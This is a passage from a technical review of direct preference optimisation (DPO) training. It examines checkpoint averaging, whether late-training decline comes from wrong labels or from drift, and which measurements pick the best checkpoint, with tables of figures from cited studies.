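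One way to avoid the choice is to average the parameters of several checkpoints. If $u_i$ is the change in the parameters between checkpoint $i-1$ and checkpoint $i$, the average of $K$ checkpoints is

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{K-i+1}{K}\, u_i.$$

An average of $K$ checkpoints includes the first change in full but only $1/K$ of the last. Averaging therefore works like lowering the learning rate after the fact, and usually leaves the model closer to where it started. In the toy model, averaging the whole run up to $t = 20$ gives an error of 0.070, which is much lower than the last checkpoint's 0.200 but clearly worse than the best checkpoint's 0.012. In real training, averaging also smooths out random jitter between steps, which the toy model doesn't have.

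Weight averaging is common outside preference training. In *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025), Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping tested it on seven combinations of network and dataset and found that it sped up training considerably but improved performance on new data only mildly. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) cites earlier work on language models that found larger gains when the learning rate was high and the checkpoints were far apart. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), averaging that language model's last six pre-training checkpoints, spaced 25 steps apart, gave consistently better results than any of the six. Averaging checkpoints this close together can smooth out short-term fluctuations, but it would not undo a long decline, because all six come from the end of the run.

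There is less evidence for preference training. *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging* (2025) tried several weighted averages of checkpoints from SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. The best average beat the final checkpoint by 0.99% on a combined score for toxicity and truthfulness. This gain is small, and some of it may be luck because it is the best of several attempts.

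Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, report a much larger gain, but they use the average differently. They study iterative DPO, which trains in rounds. After each round, the model writes new responses, a reward model scores them to form new preference pairs, and the trained model becomes the reference for the next round. If wrong labels have made the model worse, the next round starts from a bad reference. TPMM-DPO replaces that reference with a weighted average of the models from all rounds so far. It keeps those models frozen and learns only one weight for each from preference pairs, which leaves almost no capacity to memorise labels.

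They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 for three rounds on Anthropic's dialogue data, flipping a share of the labels in each round. GPT-4.1-nano judged the trained model's answers against those of the model before preference training. The table gives the win rates.

| Labels flipped | Iterative DPO, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | TPMM-DPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
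| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

Iterative DPO kept improving with clean labels, but with 10% or 30% of labels flipped, it peaked in round 2 and then declined. This supports the view that wrong labels cause the late decline, at least over three rounds with one small model. It is weaker evidence about a single DPO run, where the pairs and the reference model stay the same.

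The benefit of merging seems to have less to do with noise. In round 3, TPMM-DPO was 8.7 points ahead of iterative DPO with 10% of labels flipped, and still 6.9 points ahead with none flipped. Fu and Xue attribute the gain to a smoother reference model that combines the strengths of different rounds. The merging weights matter too. With 10% of labels flipped, a plain average of the models reached a win rate of only 63.7%. When Fu and Xue removed the term that keeps the weights spread out, the weights collapsed onto a single model and the win rate was 63.0%.

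The merged model always served only as a reference, and the final model was the one trained in the last round. The experiment therefore does not test whether averaging the checkpoints of a declining run would produce a good model. Keeping the round 2 model would have given a win rate of 61.5%, only about 2 points below the result with plain averaging, and would have saved a round of training.

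## The view that training to the last step does little harm

Keeping the last checkpoint takes no extra work, since the developer needs no validation questions, judge or selection rule. It can also be a sound choice, because the last steps use a low learning rate, which smooths out some of the jitter that an intermediate checkpoint still has. Wrong labels that the model has memorised by then may do no harm on new prompts, and an earlier checkpoint may score higher only by chance.

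On this view, with ordinary settings (a beta near 0.1, a low learning rate and one to three epochs), the late decline is too small to be worth trying to avoid. Nobody disputes that a bad enough setting can ruin a model, since Huang and colleagues found a DPO win rate of 0.5% after four epochs at beta = 0.005.

### Zephyr's three epochs

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) gave an early example in *Zephyr*, which describes a chat model built from Mistral-7B. They first fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. For each prompt, they used the response GPT-4 scored highest as the chosen one and a random pick from the other three as the rejected one. They set beta to 0.1 and used the same peak learning rate, warm-up and linear decay as the OLMo schedule, so the learning rate was much lower in the third epoch than in the first.

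After one epoch of DPO, the model ranked all its training pairs correctly and had probably memorised many of them, since UltraFeedback contains thousands of near-ties. Tunstall and colleagues called this strong overfitting and were surprised that it did not hurt the model's scores. The best model came from one epoch of supervised fine-tuning followed by three of DPO.

| Training | MT-Bench (1–10) | AlpacaEval win rate |
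|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, one epoch | 6.64 | 85.7% ± 1.2 |
| The same, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% ± 1.2 |
| The same, then three epochs of DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% ± 1.0 |

In MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates the model's answers to a question and a follow-up. In AlpacaEval, it compares the model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The two extra epochs of DPO added 4.5 points on AlpacaEval, about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference if the errors in the two scores are independent. This is decent evidence that the model improved on these benchmarks after it had fitted every training pair.

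It is less clear whether the model improved for users, because GPT-4 both supplied the preference labels and judged the results. Tunstall and colleagues point out that GPT-4 is biased towards models distilled from it and towards long answers, even incorrect ones. Both scores could have risen even if the later epochs mostly taught the model to write longer answers.

Longer DPO training did make the model worse when supervised fine-tuning had run for more than one epoch. The preference pairs were the same, so bad labels alone can't explain why one starting model declined and the other didn't. Perhaps the extra fine-tuning made UltraFeedback's responses less likely under the reference model, the condition in which Yan and colleagues saw chosen responses lose more probability. Tunstall and colleagues did not test this. Barla and colleagues used a similar starting model and the same dataset, and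 found that plain DPO's win rate dropped with further training.

### What selection gains in supervised fine-tuning

One model can't show how often the last checkpoint is good enough. Chang, Zhang and Wu studied this question in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, using 60 completed runs on mathematical problems. The runs covered 19 configurations (combinations of model, dataset, training method and run length), with models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most runs made about three passes through some 2,700 training examples, and a few made nine. Saving a checkpoint every 25 steps gave 10 to 31 candidates per run.

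They compared three ways of choosing a checkpoint:

- *Generated accuracy:* have every checkpoint answer the validation questions and keep the one with the most right answers.
- *Agreement:* find the most common answer to each question among all the checkpoints, and keep the checkpoint that gives it most often. This needs no answer key.
- *Validation loss:* keep the checkpoint that gives the reference solutions the highest average log-probability per token.

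They then scored each chosen checkpoint on separate test questions and subtracted the last checkpoint's score. The table gives the average differences in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Rule | Mathematics, 60 runs | Commonsense, 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Generated accuracy | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) |
| Agreement | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) | +0.12 (−0.03 to +0.28) |
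| Validation loss | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |

The mathematical comparison reanalysed existing runs and used 305 to 313 validation examples. The commonsense comparison is a proper replication, because Chang and colleagues fixed the protocol before training 12 new models, chose checkpoints with 1,024 validation questions, and only then scored them on 4,000 test questions.

Chang and colleagues call a result inconclusive when its interval includes zero, because such an interval does not show that choosing a checkpoint and keeping the last one are equally good. But in the mathematical runs, an average gain of more than about 0.4 points from choosing by either accuracy or agreement would be hard to reconcile with the data. The result for validation loss is clearer, since choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have been worse, on average, than keeping the last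 one.

With only 32 validation examples, the accuracy rule chose checkpoints that were on average 0.31 points worse than the last one. Using the full validation set removed that deficit but didn't produce a lead. In a third analysis, which used 1,024 distinct questions for 12 of the existing mathematical runs, the accuracy rule had a larger gain of 0.35 points, but the interval ran from −0.36 to +1.34.

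The gain from selection looks larger when checkpoints are chosen with hindsight. In a slightly larger set of 75 runs, the checkpoint with the highest test score beat the last one by 0.97 points on average. Much of that gain was luck, since picking the checkpoint that scored highest on half the test questions gave a gain of 1.33 points on that half and 0.05 on the other. Selection may still matter in some runs, even if the average gain is small. The accuracy rule beat the last checkpoint in 9 of the 19 configurations and lost to it in 10, which could reflect real differences between configurations or noise.

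All of this evidence concerns supervised fine-tuning, so it applies to DPO only by analogy, and one important difference weakens the analogy. Supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of a good answer, while DPO can lower the probabilities of both responses in a pair, so DPO runs can decline much further. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the win rate fell by about 18 points between the first epoch and the fourth, even at the more usual beta of 0.05. A couple of hundred prompts would be enough to detect a gap of that size. Checkpoint selection looks nearly worthless in the supervised runs because they end close to their best, but DPO runs may not.

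### Rising loss and steady accuracy

A late rise in held-out loss can be a poor reason to stop training, as it was for some of the runs in *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*. The researchers fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on 6,196 records of a model searching the web and using other tools to answer questions about images. They edited the records in several ways, such as deleting searches that led nowhere or merging parallel searches into one step. Held-out loss rose from about 0.65 at step 600 to about 0.75 at step 1,350 on all three versions in the table below, which gives average accuracy on four benchmarks.

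| Training data | Step 600 | Step 800 | Step 1,396 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead ends deleted | 50.04% | 46.45% | 45.11% |
| Dead ends deleted, parallel steps merged | 47.68% | 47.89% | 48.10% |
| The same with a looser rule for merging | 46.90% | 47.22% | 47.55% |

The two versions with merged steps improved until the end, but only by 0.42 and 0.65 points. The benchmarks have 1,101 questions in total, so each average has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and these gains could be due to chance. The fall of 4.9 points in the top row is harder to attribute to chance. The model scored 44.68% before any fine-tuning, so keeping the last checkpoint would have lost nearly all the benefit of training.

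These runs are good evidence against stopping whenever held-out loss rises, but poor evidence that the last checkpoint is safe.

### When a network learns the noise first

The usual argument for early stopping assumes that a network learns shared patterns before it memorises wrong labels. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the opposite order in small networks that learn addition modulo 113, where totals wrap round at 113 as hours do at 12 on a clock. Liu and Lu trained the networks on half of the 12,769 possible sums, after replacing a share of the answers with random wrong ones.

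The networks began to fit the wrong answers slightly before the correct ones. They soon reproduced the whole training set, errors included, and accuracy on new sums rose only much later. Even after memorising every error, large networks could generalise well. With 80% of the training answers wrong, their direct outputs were poor, but they had learned the rule. These networks represent addition with repeating waves, and when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron, accuracy on new sums was nearly perfect. A developer who stopped training early would have had a network that had fit some of the errors but not yet learned the rule.

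This challenges the order of learning that Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak proved for clustered data. It also shows that a network can memorise errors without losing what it has learned, although recovering that knowledge may take a purpose-built method. When Liu and Lu applied a similar filter to a transformer, the type of network used in language models, its accuracy on new sums rose from 76.8% to 87.8%, and the share of wrong training answers it reproduced fell from 100% to 36.8%.

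This setting is very different from preference training. Knowing one of the two numbers gives no information about their sum modulo 113, so the correct answers offer no easy cue to learn first, whereas preference data contain many, such as politeness and length. Liu and Lu also trained for 200,000 epochs and used the whole dataset in every step, while DPO typically runs for one to three epochs in small batches. Their explanation depends on using the whole dataset, because every step then repeats the same push towards the wrong labels. With small batches, successive steps contain different errors, and Liu and Lu expect the effect to weaken or disappear.

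They report the same order in a network that recognises handwritten digits, but the figures don't support it. With 5% of labels wrong, the network matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones after one epoch. A network with the same accuracy that had memorised nothing would match about 10.8% of the wrong labels, because it would miss the true digit 97.1% of the time and one in nine of those misses would match a random wrong label by chance. By the second epoch, the network matched 46.3% of the correct labels and only 6.5% of the wrong ones.

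The experiment also can't address drift towards responses outside the data. The arithmetic network's loss covers all 113 possible answers, while DPO's loss on each example covers only two of an astronomical number of possible responses.

### DPO as preparation for reinforcement learning

A late decline may matter less when another stage of training follows DPO. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe a model for legal, tax and news work that they built from an open model with 397 billion parameters. They used two stages of DPO to cheaply teach it things like output formats and tool use, then improved it with reinforcement learning.

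Reinforcement learning can repair some of the damage that DPO does, because it gives the model feedback on its own responses and DPO does not. If DPO has made a poor response likely, the model will soon produce it and get a low reward, and training will make that response less likely. Chen and colleagues also left out the usual KL penalty during reinforcement learning, so nothing in the objective kept the model close to the DPO checkpoint and its faults.

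Reinforcement learning can't easily restore a good response that has become too rare to appear in its samples. Suppose the trainer draws 16 responses to each prompt. A good response with a probability of 1% will appear at least once in 15% of those groups. If DPO has cut its probability to 0.01%, it will appear in only 0.16% of them, so the trainer will rarely have a chance to reinforce it.

For this reason, an average score can be a bad way to compare checkpoints before reinforcement learning. Suppose one checkpoint always writes responses with a reward of 0.6. Another writes responses with a reward of 1 a fifth of the time and 0.4 otherwise, so its average is 0.52. The best of eight responses will have an average reward of 0.60 for the first checkpoint and 0.90 for the second. Chen and colleagues' training method rewards a response for being better than others to the same prompt, so it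 could not improve the first checkpoint, whose responses all have the same reward.

Chen and colleagues therefore measured the expected best reward among $k$ responses (reward@k) on prompts held out from DPO. The final DPO checkpoint beat the pre-DPO model in all four groups of tasks and at every $k$ they tried. This is reassuring about DPO as a whole, but it does not show that the last steps were harmless, because they did not report the same test for earlier DPO checkpoints or compare reinforcement learning runs started from different checkpoints.

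They also trained carefully. They added a supervised loss on the chosen responses and averaged the implicit reward over tokens to reduce the influence of length. The second stage lasted only 67 steps (one epoch) and used a lower learning rate and a larger beta to preserve what the model had learned in the first. Their results are therefore weak evidence about what happens in a long run of plain DPO.

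The problem of choosing a checkpoint returns when reinforcement learning follows DPO. *Limite 1B* (2026) reports on a small language model that also went through DPO before reinforcement learning. Its developers continued two reinforcement learning runs past the checkpoints they kept, numbers 213 and 179.

### Choosing a checkpoint or choosing a run

Developers who select checkpoints can reply that the last checkpoint looks good only after someone has chosen how long to train. Tunstall and colleagues compared different numbers of epochs of supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and kept the combination with the best MT-Bench score. If they had chosen two epochs of supervised fine-tuning and then trained to the last step of DPO, they would have had one of the models that got worse.

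*Olmo 3* makes the same kind of choice by varying the amount of data. Its developers trained each DPO model for one epoch, compared the models on a suite of benchmarks and read some of their answers. They concluded that "early stopping is important for performant preference tuning". Yet each candidate was the final checkpoint of its own run, after the learning rate had followed its full schedule. This avoids the main drawback of an intermediate checkpoint but requires a separate run for every length. Developers can therefore limit the amount of training and still keep the final checkpoint.

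After its supervised results, the agent study recommended choosing checkpoints within a run by performance on the actual task rather than by held-out loss. Its DPO experiments did this, saving a checkpoint every 50 steps in runs of 200 or 300 steps and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on a development set. Testing took a lot of computation in the supervised runs, because each checkpoint had to work through whole tasks with many tool calls. The study therefore tested only four checkpoints for each edited dataset, so the true peaks may lie between them.

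Selecting a checkpoint can be worthwhile even if it does nothing for most runs. Suppose that choosing by accuracy loses 0.33 points in an ordinary run, the pessimistic end of the interval for the mathematical runs, and saves 5 points in a run that declines as badly as the one with dead ends deleted. Selection then gains more than it loses on average if more than about one run in 16 declines that badly. This calculation is rough because it combines results from different tasks and assumes that the developer's test would catch the decline.

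## Labels or drift: what the training curves and noise experiments show

The late decline has two main candidate causes. The model may memorise wrong labels, or its probability may drift to responses the data never covered.

If wrong labels cause the decline in win rate, adding more of them should lower the peak, make it come earlier and deepen the decline that follows. With clean labels, win rate shouldn't decline. If drift is the cause, win rate should decline even with clean labels once the model has moved far enough from the reference. The decline should then depend on the KL divergence between the two, whichever mix of beta, loss and training time produced it.

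Some of these predictions are weak tests. In the toy model of early stopping, doubling the noise term moves the best stopping time only from 2.9 to 2.6, but doubles the eventual error from 0.5 to 1. An experimenter who saves a checkpoint every quarter of an epoch could easily miss the change in timing, but not the larger error. KL divergence doesn't settle the question either, because a model that memorises labels also moves away from the reference. The two explanations differ most in what they predict for clean labels.

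### The first broad measurement

In their 2024 study, Rafailov and colleagues trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 human-labelled pairs of TL;DR summaries. They used three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven values of beta, and trained a model for one epoch on each of the 63 combinations of size, loss and beta. Each model then summarised 256 held-out posts, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with those in the dataset. They also measured how far each model had moved from the reference model at several points during the epoch and at the end.

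With all three losses, win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence from the reference model increased. Models trained with a smaller beta ended up further from the reference. Within single runs, most models with a small beta did best after about a quarter of the epoch, then got worse while KL divergence kept rising. Rafailov and colleagues found a similar relation between KL divergence and win rate when they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on Anthropic's dialogue data.

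A quarter of an epoch is about 180 steps here, and the learning rate was warming up for the first 150. If it stayed constant afterwards, the best checkpoint had received about 16% of the run's learning rate, summed over all steps. The true peak could be even earlier, since there were few checkpoints. Each score also has a standard error of about 3 points for 256 prompts, so a dip in a single run is weak evidence, but the same rise and fall appeared in many runs.

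Rafailov and colleagues fitted the hump with Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curve, $R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, replacing the gold score with win rate. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but about the same as that of a quadratic in $d$. The data therefore support a hump but don't favour this particular formula.

$R$ is zero at $d = 0$, so it must mean the gain over the starting model. The formula also implies that this gain returns to zero at $e$ (about 2.7) times the distance of the peak, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. These ratios come from the shape of the formula, whatever $a$ and $b$ are, so they are a rough guide at best.

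At the same beta, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference than the larger models, won fewer comparisons and began to over-optimise almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model declined less. If memorised errors caused the decline, the larger model would be expected to decline more, because it should find it easier to memorise individual pairs. The results fit better with drift, or with small models learning cruder rules.

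IPO's smaller decline fits either explanation, because a loss that stops widening the margin between two responses once it reaches a fixed target will limit both memorising and drift.

### A decline within the first epoch

Every run used these same human-labelled pairs, and the labels contained an unknown amount of error and disagreement. Without a clean-label run for comparison, the study cannot separate the effects of label noise from those of drift.

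The damage appears after 180 steps, however, when the model is still on its first pass through the data and has met each pair at most once. (Some posts may appear in more than one pair, which would allow a little repetition.) Each batch is therefore a fresh sample, and on average its gradient points the same way as the gradient over all possible pairs, wrong labels included. Random errors slow learning under these conditions, as in the politeness example, but the model has little opportunity to memorise any particular one. If memorising were the main problem, we would expect the damage to appear in the second or third epoch.

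Systematic errors are harder to rule out. A bias towards long summaries recurs in every batch, so a model can learn it in a single pass. Correcting for length did not remove the hump, but other biases may remain uncorrected.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest a reason why a small beta could cause trouble even with perfect labels. They treat a language model as implicitly estimating a value $Q$ for every possible next token. The value of a partial response then combines the estimates for all the tokens that could follow it:

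$$V = \beta \log \sum_{v} e^{Q_v/\beta}.$$

The data contain only a few of these continuations, so most of the estimates are extrapolations. Suppose ten tokens all have a true value of 0, but the model wrongly estimates one of them at 0.5. This mistake raises $V$ by 0.08 at beta = 0.5 and by 0.28 at beta = 0.1. As beta approaches zero, the increase approaches the full 0.5. A smaller beta therefore gives the largest overestimate more influence. The inflated $V$ feeds into the estimate for the previous token, so the error can spread backwards through the response. This is a plausible explanation for why loosely constrained runs decline soonest, but it is a theoretical argument that was not tested separately.

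### Several epochs, with conflicting results

Barla and colleagues ran DPO for longer, training 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback at beta = 0.1. After every epoch, they compared each model's answers with those of its starting model. The win rate rose during the first few epochs and then dropped considerably for every base model they tried.

They used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, so training must have changed which tokens the model ranked first. Occasionally sampling a bad token can't explain the drop. Rafailov and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, where even a small shift of probability towards poor tokens can affect the output.

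Zephyr appears to contradict this result, since it improved between one and three epochs of DPO on the same dataset with the same beta. Barla and colleagues also used a public version of Zephyr's supervised model as one of their starting models, but the two experiments differed in other ways.

| | Barla and colleagues | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters trained | LoRA adapters | All |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0000005 |
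| When scored | After every epoch | After one epoch and after three |
| Judge | Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | GPT-4 |
| Opponent on AlpacaEval | The starting model | An older OpenAI model |

The two results may not conflict. If win rate peaks after "the first few epochs", a three-epoch run could end before the decline begins. Zephyr's learning rate was also very low in the third epoch, and its peak rate was a twentieth of the other run's. But the other run trained adapters, which usually need a higher rate than full training, so the difference in how far the models moved may have been smaller than that. The choice of judge may matter too, because the judge, GPT-4, had also supplied Zephyr's preference labels.

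Zephyr's results count against the label explanation. Its scores kept rising after it had fitted every training pair, so if GPT-4's judgements are a fair guide, any label errors it had memorised by then did little damage.

Barla and colleagues did not vary the labels, so their curves cannot distinguish label memorisation from drift. Over several epochs, a model has time for both.

### Adding wrong labels on purpose

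Flipping some of the labels is the most direct way to test the effect of label noise. Liang and colleagues cite an early result, from a 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler, that 10% more noise may reduce DPO's win rate by 30%. Liang's group found much smaller effects in its own experiments, where flipping 40% of the labels lowered plain DPO's score by about 8 points on UltraFeedback and 13 on TL;DR.

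Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026) report a more recent test in *TUR-DPO*. Their method changes DPO to reward well-structured reasoning and give less weight to pairs where the reasoning is hard to assess. They trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Labels flipped | DPO | TUR-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7 | 62.8 |
| 10% | 56.2 | 60.9 |
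| 20% | 47.6 | 55.9 |
| 30% | 42.1 | 51.3 |

These figures are probably all accuracies, although Abas and colleagues call them win rates. The scores in the top row are identical to the percentages of problems that the two methods solved in their main results. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The small drop at 10% could be chance, but the later drops are far too large for that.

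If the figures are accuracies, DPO with 20% of labels flipped left the model below the 52.3% it scored before preference training. Random flips at that rate should weaken what the model learns without reversing it, so something else must have gone wrong, such as memorisation or drift.

It is unclear when the flipped labels began to harm the model. Abas and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and kept the best one on validation data. If they did the same in the runs with flipped labels, the table gives the best scores rather than the final ones, and these fall as more labels are flipped, as the label explanation predicts. But a model that improves first and memorises errors later should have had a good early checkpoint, and with 20% of labels flipped, the checkpoint they kept was 4.7 points below the starting model. Perhaps the model peaked before step 2,000, their selection rule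 missed the peak, or the harm was there from the start. They do not report which step was best.

The dataset was also noisy before any labels were flipped. A language model had ranked the solutions, with help from automatic checks. Across all the tasks in the study, human agreement ranged from 72% on the hardest pairs to 90% on the clearest. If 20% of the original labels were already wrong, flipping 30% of all labels at random would raise the share of wrong labels to 38%.

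Qu and colleagues scored every method against plain DPO trained on the same flipped data, so their results show which method did best at each flip rate, but not how much DPO itself deteriorated.

On TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, IPO lost 51.5% of its comparisons with DPO and won 10%. With 40% flipped, it lost 24.4% and won 11.3%, and the rest were ties. The flips seem to have reduced DPO's advantage, but even at 40%, DPO, whose loss doesn't limit the margin, did better than IPO, which was designed to prevent overfitting. This suggests DPO had not gone far past its peak after one epoch, although poorly chosen settings for IPO could produce the same result.

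### Lower scores are not the same as a late decline

A run trained with some labels flipped can end with lower performance than an unflipped run without ever having declined, because flipped labels carry less information. When preferences are weak, flipping a share $\epsilon$ of the labels has roughly the same effect as keeping a fraction $(1-2\epsilon)^2$ of the pairs. At 30% flips the fraction is 0.16, so the 64,000 GSM8K training pairs would be equivalent to about 10,000 unflipped ones. Even a developer who stops at the ideal step will therefore lose some performance. An experimenter has to track performance throughout training to show that flips cause the decline.

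Fu and Xue's iterative DPO comes closest. Its win rate rose through all three rounds without added flips but peaked in the second with 10% or 30% flipped, just as the label explanation predicts. (With 50% or more flipped, the labels contain nothing useful to learn, so those runs don't test the prediction.)

The result may not carry over to ordinary DPO, because iterative DPO trains on fresh responses in every round. If the model has drifted towards a bad response, it will probably generate that response in the next round, and the reward model can then mark it as rejected. Iterative training therefore corrects much of the drift, which leaves wrong labels as the main remaining problem. Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and has no such correction, so its performance might decline even with clean labels.

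### Runs with clean labels

If the preferred response is always the one that a reward model scores higher, the labels contain no random error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used such labels, and their gold score still declined. Aouad and colleagues made two versions of a dataset of 300,000 comparisons. In one, the preferred response was always the one with the higher reward from their 70-billion-parameter gold model. In the other, they drew each label at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels.

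The noise made surprisingly little difference to the overall pattern. In both versions, the best achievable gold reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, although the noisy results fitted that curve less closely. Their theory also gives the same upper limit for clean and noisy labels. If gold rewards have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the model may move a KL divergence of $K$ from the reference, the gain is at most

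$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Take $p$ = 1%. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit stops rising once $K$ reaches 8.7, and with 600 comparisons it stops at 2.6. Beyond that point, more optimisation can't raise the limit even if every label is right. But a limit that stops rising is not a decline, and neither study used DPO. Both trained an explicit reward model and optimised against it.

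The toy experiments show that DPO can drift even without wrong labels. In the small network that Yan and colleagues trained, unseen responses gained probability although every label was correct. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar drift at beta = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 in a tree experiment with a single, uncontradicted preference. Their DPO results were erratic, however. In one run the preferred path kept a substantial share of the probability, and three repeats were also noisy. The experiments don't show how much drift harms a real language model, since the paths in the tree have no quality to measure.

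### An experiment that could separate the causes

A decisive experiment would vary the flip rate, beta and training length together, starting from labels known to be clean. A gold reward model could supply those labels and later score the trained models' responses, so that training and testing use the same standard of quality.

One reasonable design would cross flip rates of 0%, 10%, 20% and 40% with betas of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. Three random seeds for each combination would give 48 runs. Each would last four epochs, with frequent checkpoints in the first epoch, where Rafailov and colleagues found the peak. The experimenter would record the gold score and the KL divergence at every checkpoint.

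If the clean runs improved to the end and only the runs with flipped labels declined, wrong labels would be the cause. If both declined equally at the same KL divergence, the cause would be drift. A mixture of the two seems more likely to me.

The fall in the clean runs would then measure the contribution of drift, and any extra fall in the flipped runs would measure the contribution of the labels. The runs should be compared at equal KL divergence as well as at equal numbers of steps. Flipped labels limit the growth of the margin, so a clean run could drift further in the same number of steps.

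The results would be easier to interpret if the experimenter also counted how many flipped pairs the model ranks according to their wrong labels. If the gold score fell before that count rose, memorising the wrong labels could not be the cause of the fall. Clean runs on smaller datasets would also help, for example with 36% of the pairs to match a flip rate of 20%. These would show how much of the lost performance comes from having less information and how much from the wrong labels.

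Existing studies fill parts of this grid.

| Study | Flips added | Beta | Training length | Source of original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | None | Seven values | Several points in one epoch | People |
| Huang and colleagues | None | Varied | One to four epochs | People |
| Barla and colleagues | None | 0.1 | Every epoch | GPT-4 |
| Abas and colleagues | 0–30% | One setting | Selected checkpoint only | Language model |
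| Qu and colleagues | 20–40% | One setting | End of one epoch | People |
| Fu and Xue | 0–70% | One setting | Three rounds with new pairs | Reward model |

The studies that varied beta and training length did not flip any labels, and most of the studies that flipped labels reported only one score per run. Only Fu and Xue both flipped labels and took repeated measurements, but they replaced the training pairs between rounds.

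Even a much smaller experiment would help. Someone could use a gold reward model to relabel the TL;DR pairs from Rafailov and colleagues, then repeat one of the loosely constrained runs with 0% and 20% of the labels flipped. If the clean run still peaked after a quarter of an epoch, wrong labels could not be the main reason for the early decline.

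## Which measurements find the best checkpoint

Developers would ideally rank checkpoints by the quality of the answers that users will get, but nobody can measure that before release, so they rely on substitutes. Loss, accuracy, margin and the chosen response's implicit reward use only the held-out pairs, so they take little work. The other measures test what the model itself writes, which takes longer.

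| Signal | What it can detect | What it can miss | Work per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | Wrong or overconfident predictions of labels | The quality of new responses | One pass over the held-out pairs |
| Held-out accuracy | Pairs that the model ranks against their labels | Both responses losing probability | The same pass |
| Margin | How strongly the model separates the pairs | Whether separating them further helps | The same pass |
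| Chosen response's implicit reward | Good responses becoming less likely | Which responses replace them | The same pass |
| KL divergence | Total movement from the reference model | Whether the movement is an improvement | Generating responses and scoring them under both models |
| Response length | Growing wordiness | All other changes in quality | Generating responses |
| Win rate under a judge | Changes in overall quality | Faults that the judge likes or overlooks | Generating and judging responses |
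| Separate reward model | Small changes in average quality | Faults unlike anything in its training data | Generating and scoring responses |
| Tests of unrelated skills | Forgetting | Changes in tone, style or honesty | Running each test |

Commercial training services already report some of these measurements. Together AI's customer guide, *Preference fine-tuning*, lists accuracy, KL divergence and the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses among the metrics for DPO runs.

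### Held-out loss

Held-out loss is the usual measure for choosing a checkpoint in supervised learning, and some developers use it for DPO too. Together AI's *Early stopping* describes an optional feature that, by default, ends a run after two evaluations in a row fail to improve on the lowest validation loss. The customer then gets the checkpoint with the lowest loss. In the guide's example, a run planned for 120 steps ends at step 72, and the customer gets the checkpoint from step 48.

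Choosing a checkpoint by its loss saves money, but there is little evidence that it finds the best DPO model. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) plotted each checkpoint's loss against its win rate and found no strong relationship. They contrast this with ordinary language-model training, where a lower loss usually means a better model.

In the DPO runs by Barla and colleagues, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss would have meant stopping too early. A higher loss tended to go with a better win rate.

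In another experiment, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss would have stopped training too late. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* describes a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO for one epoch, with GPT-4 judging 500 of its responses at each of several checkpoints. Once the model had moved some way from the reference model, its win rate fell while its held-out loss was still improving. Because the lowest-loss checkpoint can be either too early or too late, a developer can't correct the error by always choosing a slightly later one.

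Wrong labels in the held-out data may be one reason training is stopped too early, because they penalise confident predictions. Suppose a model ranks every held-out pair correctly with a margin of 3, but 25% of the labels are flipped. Its mean loss is 0.799, worse than the untrained model's 0.693.

### Accuracy and margin

Accuracy avoids that problem because it depends only on the sign of the margin. But Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC. For IPO they found a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both predicted labels better and wrote better summaries. The correlation disappeared among models of the same size, so it doesn't help in choosing between checkpoints from one run, which are all the same size.

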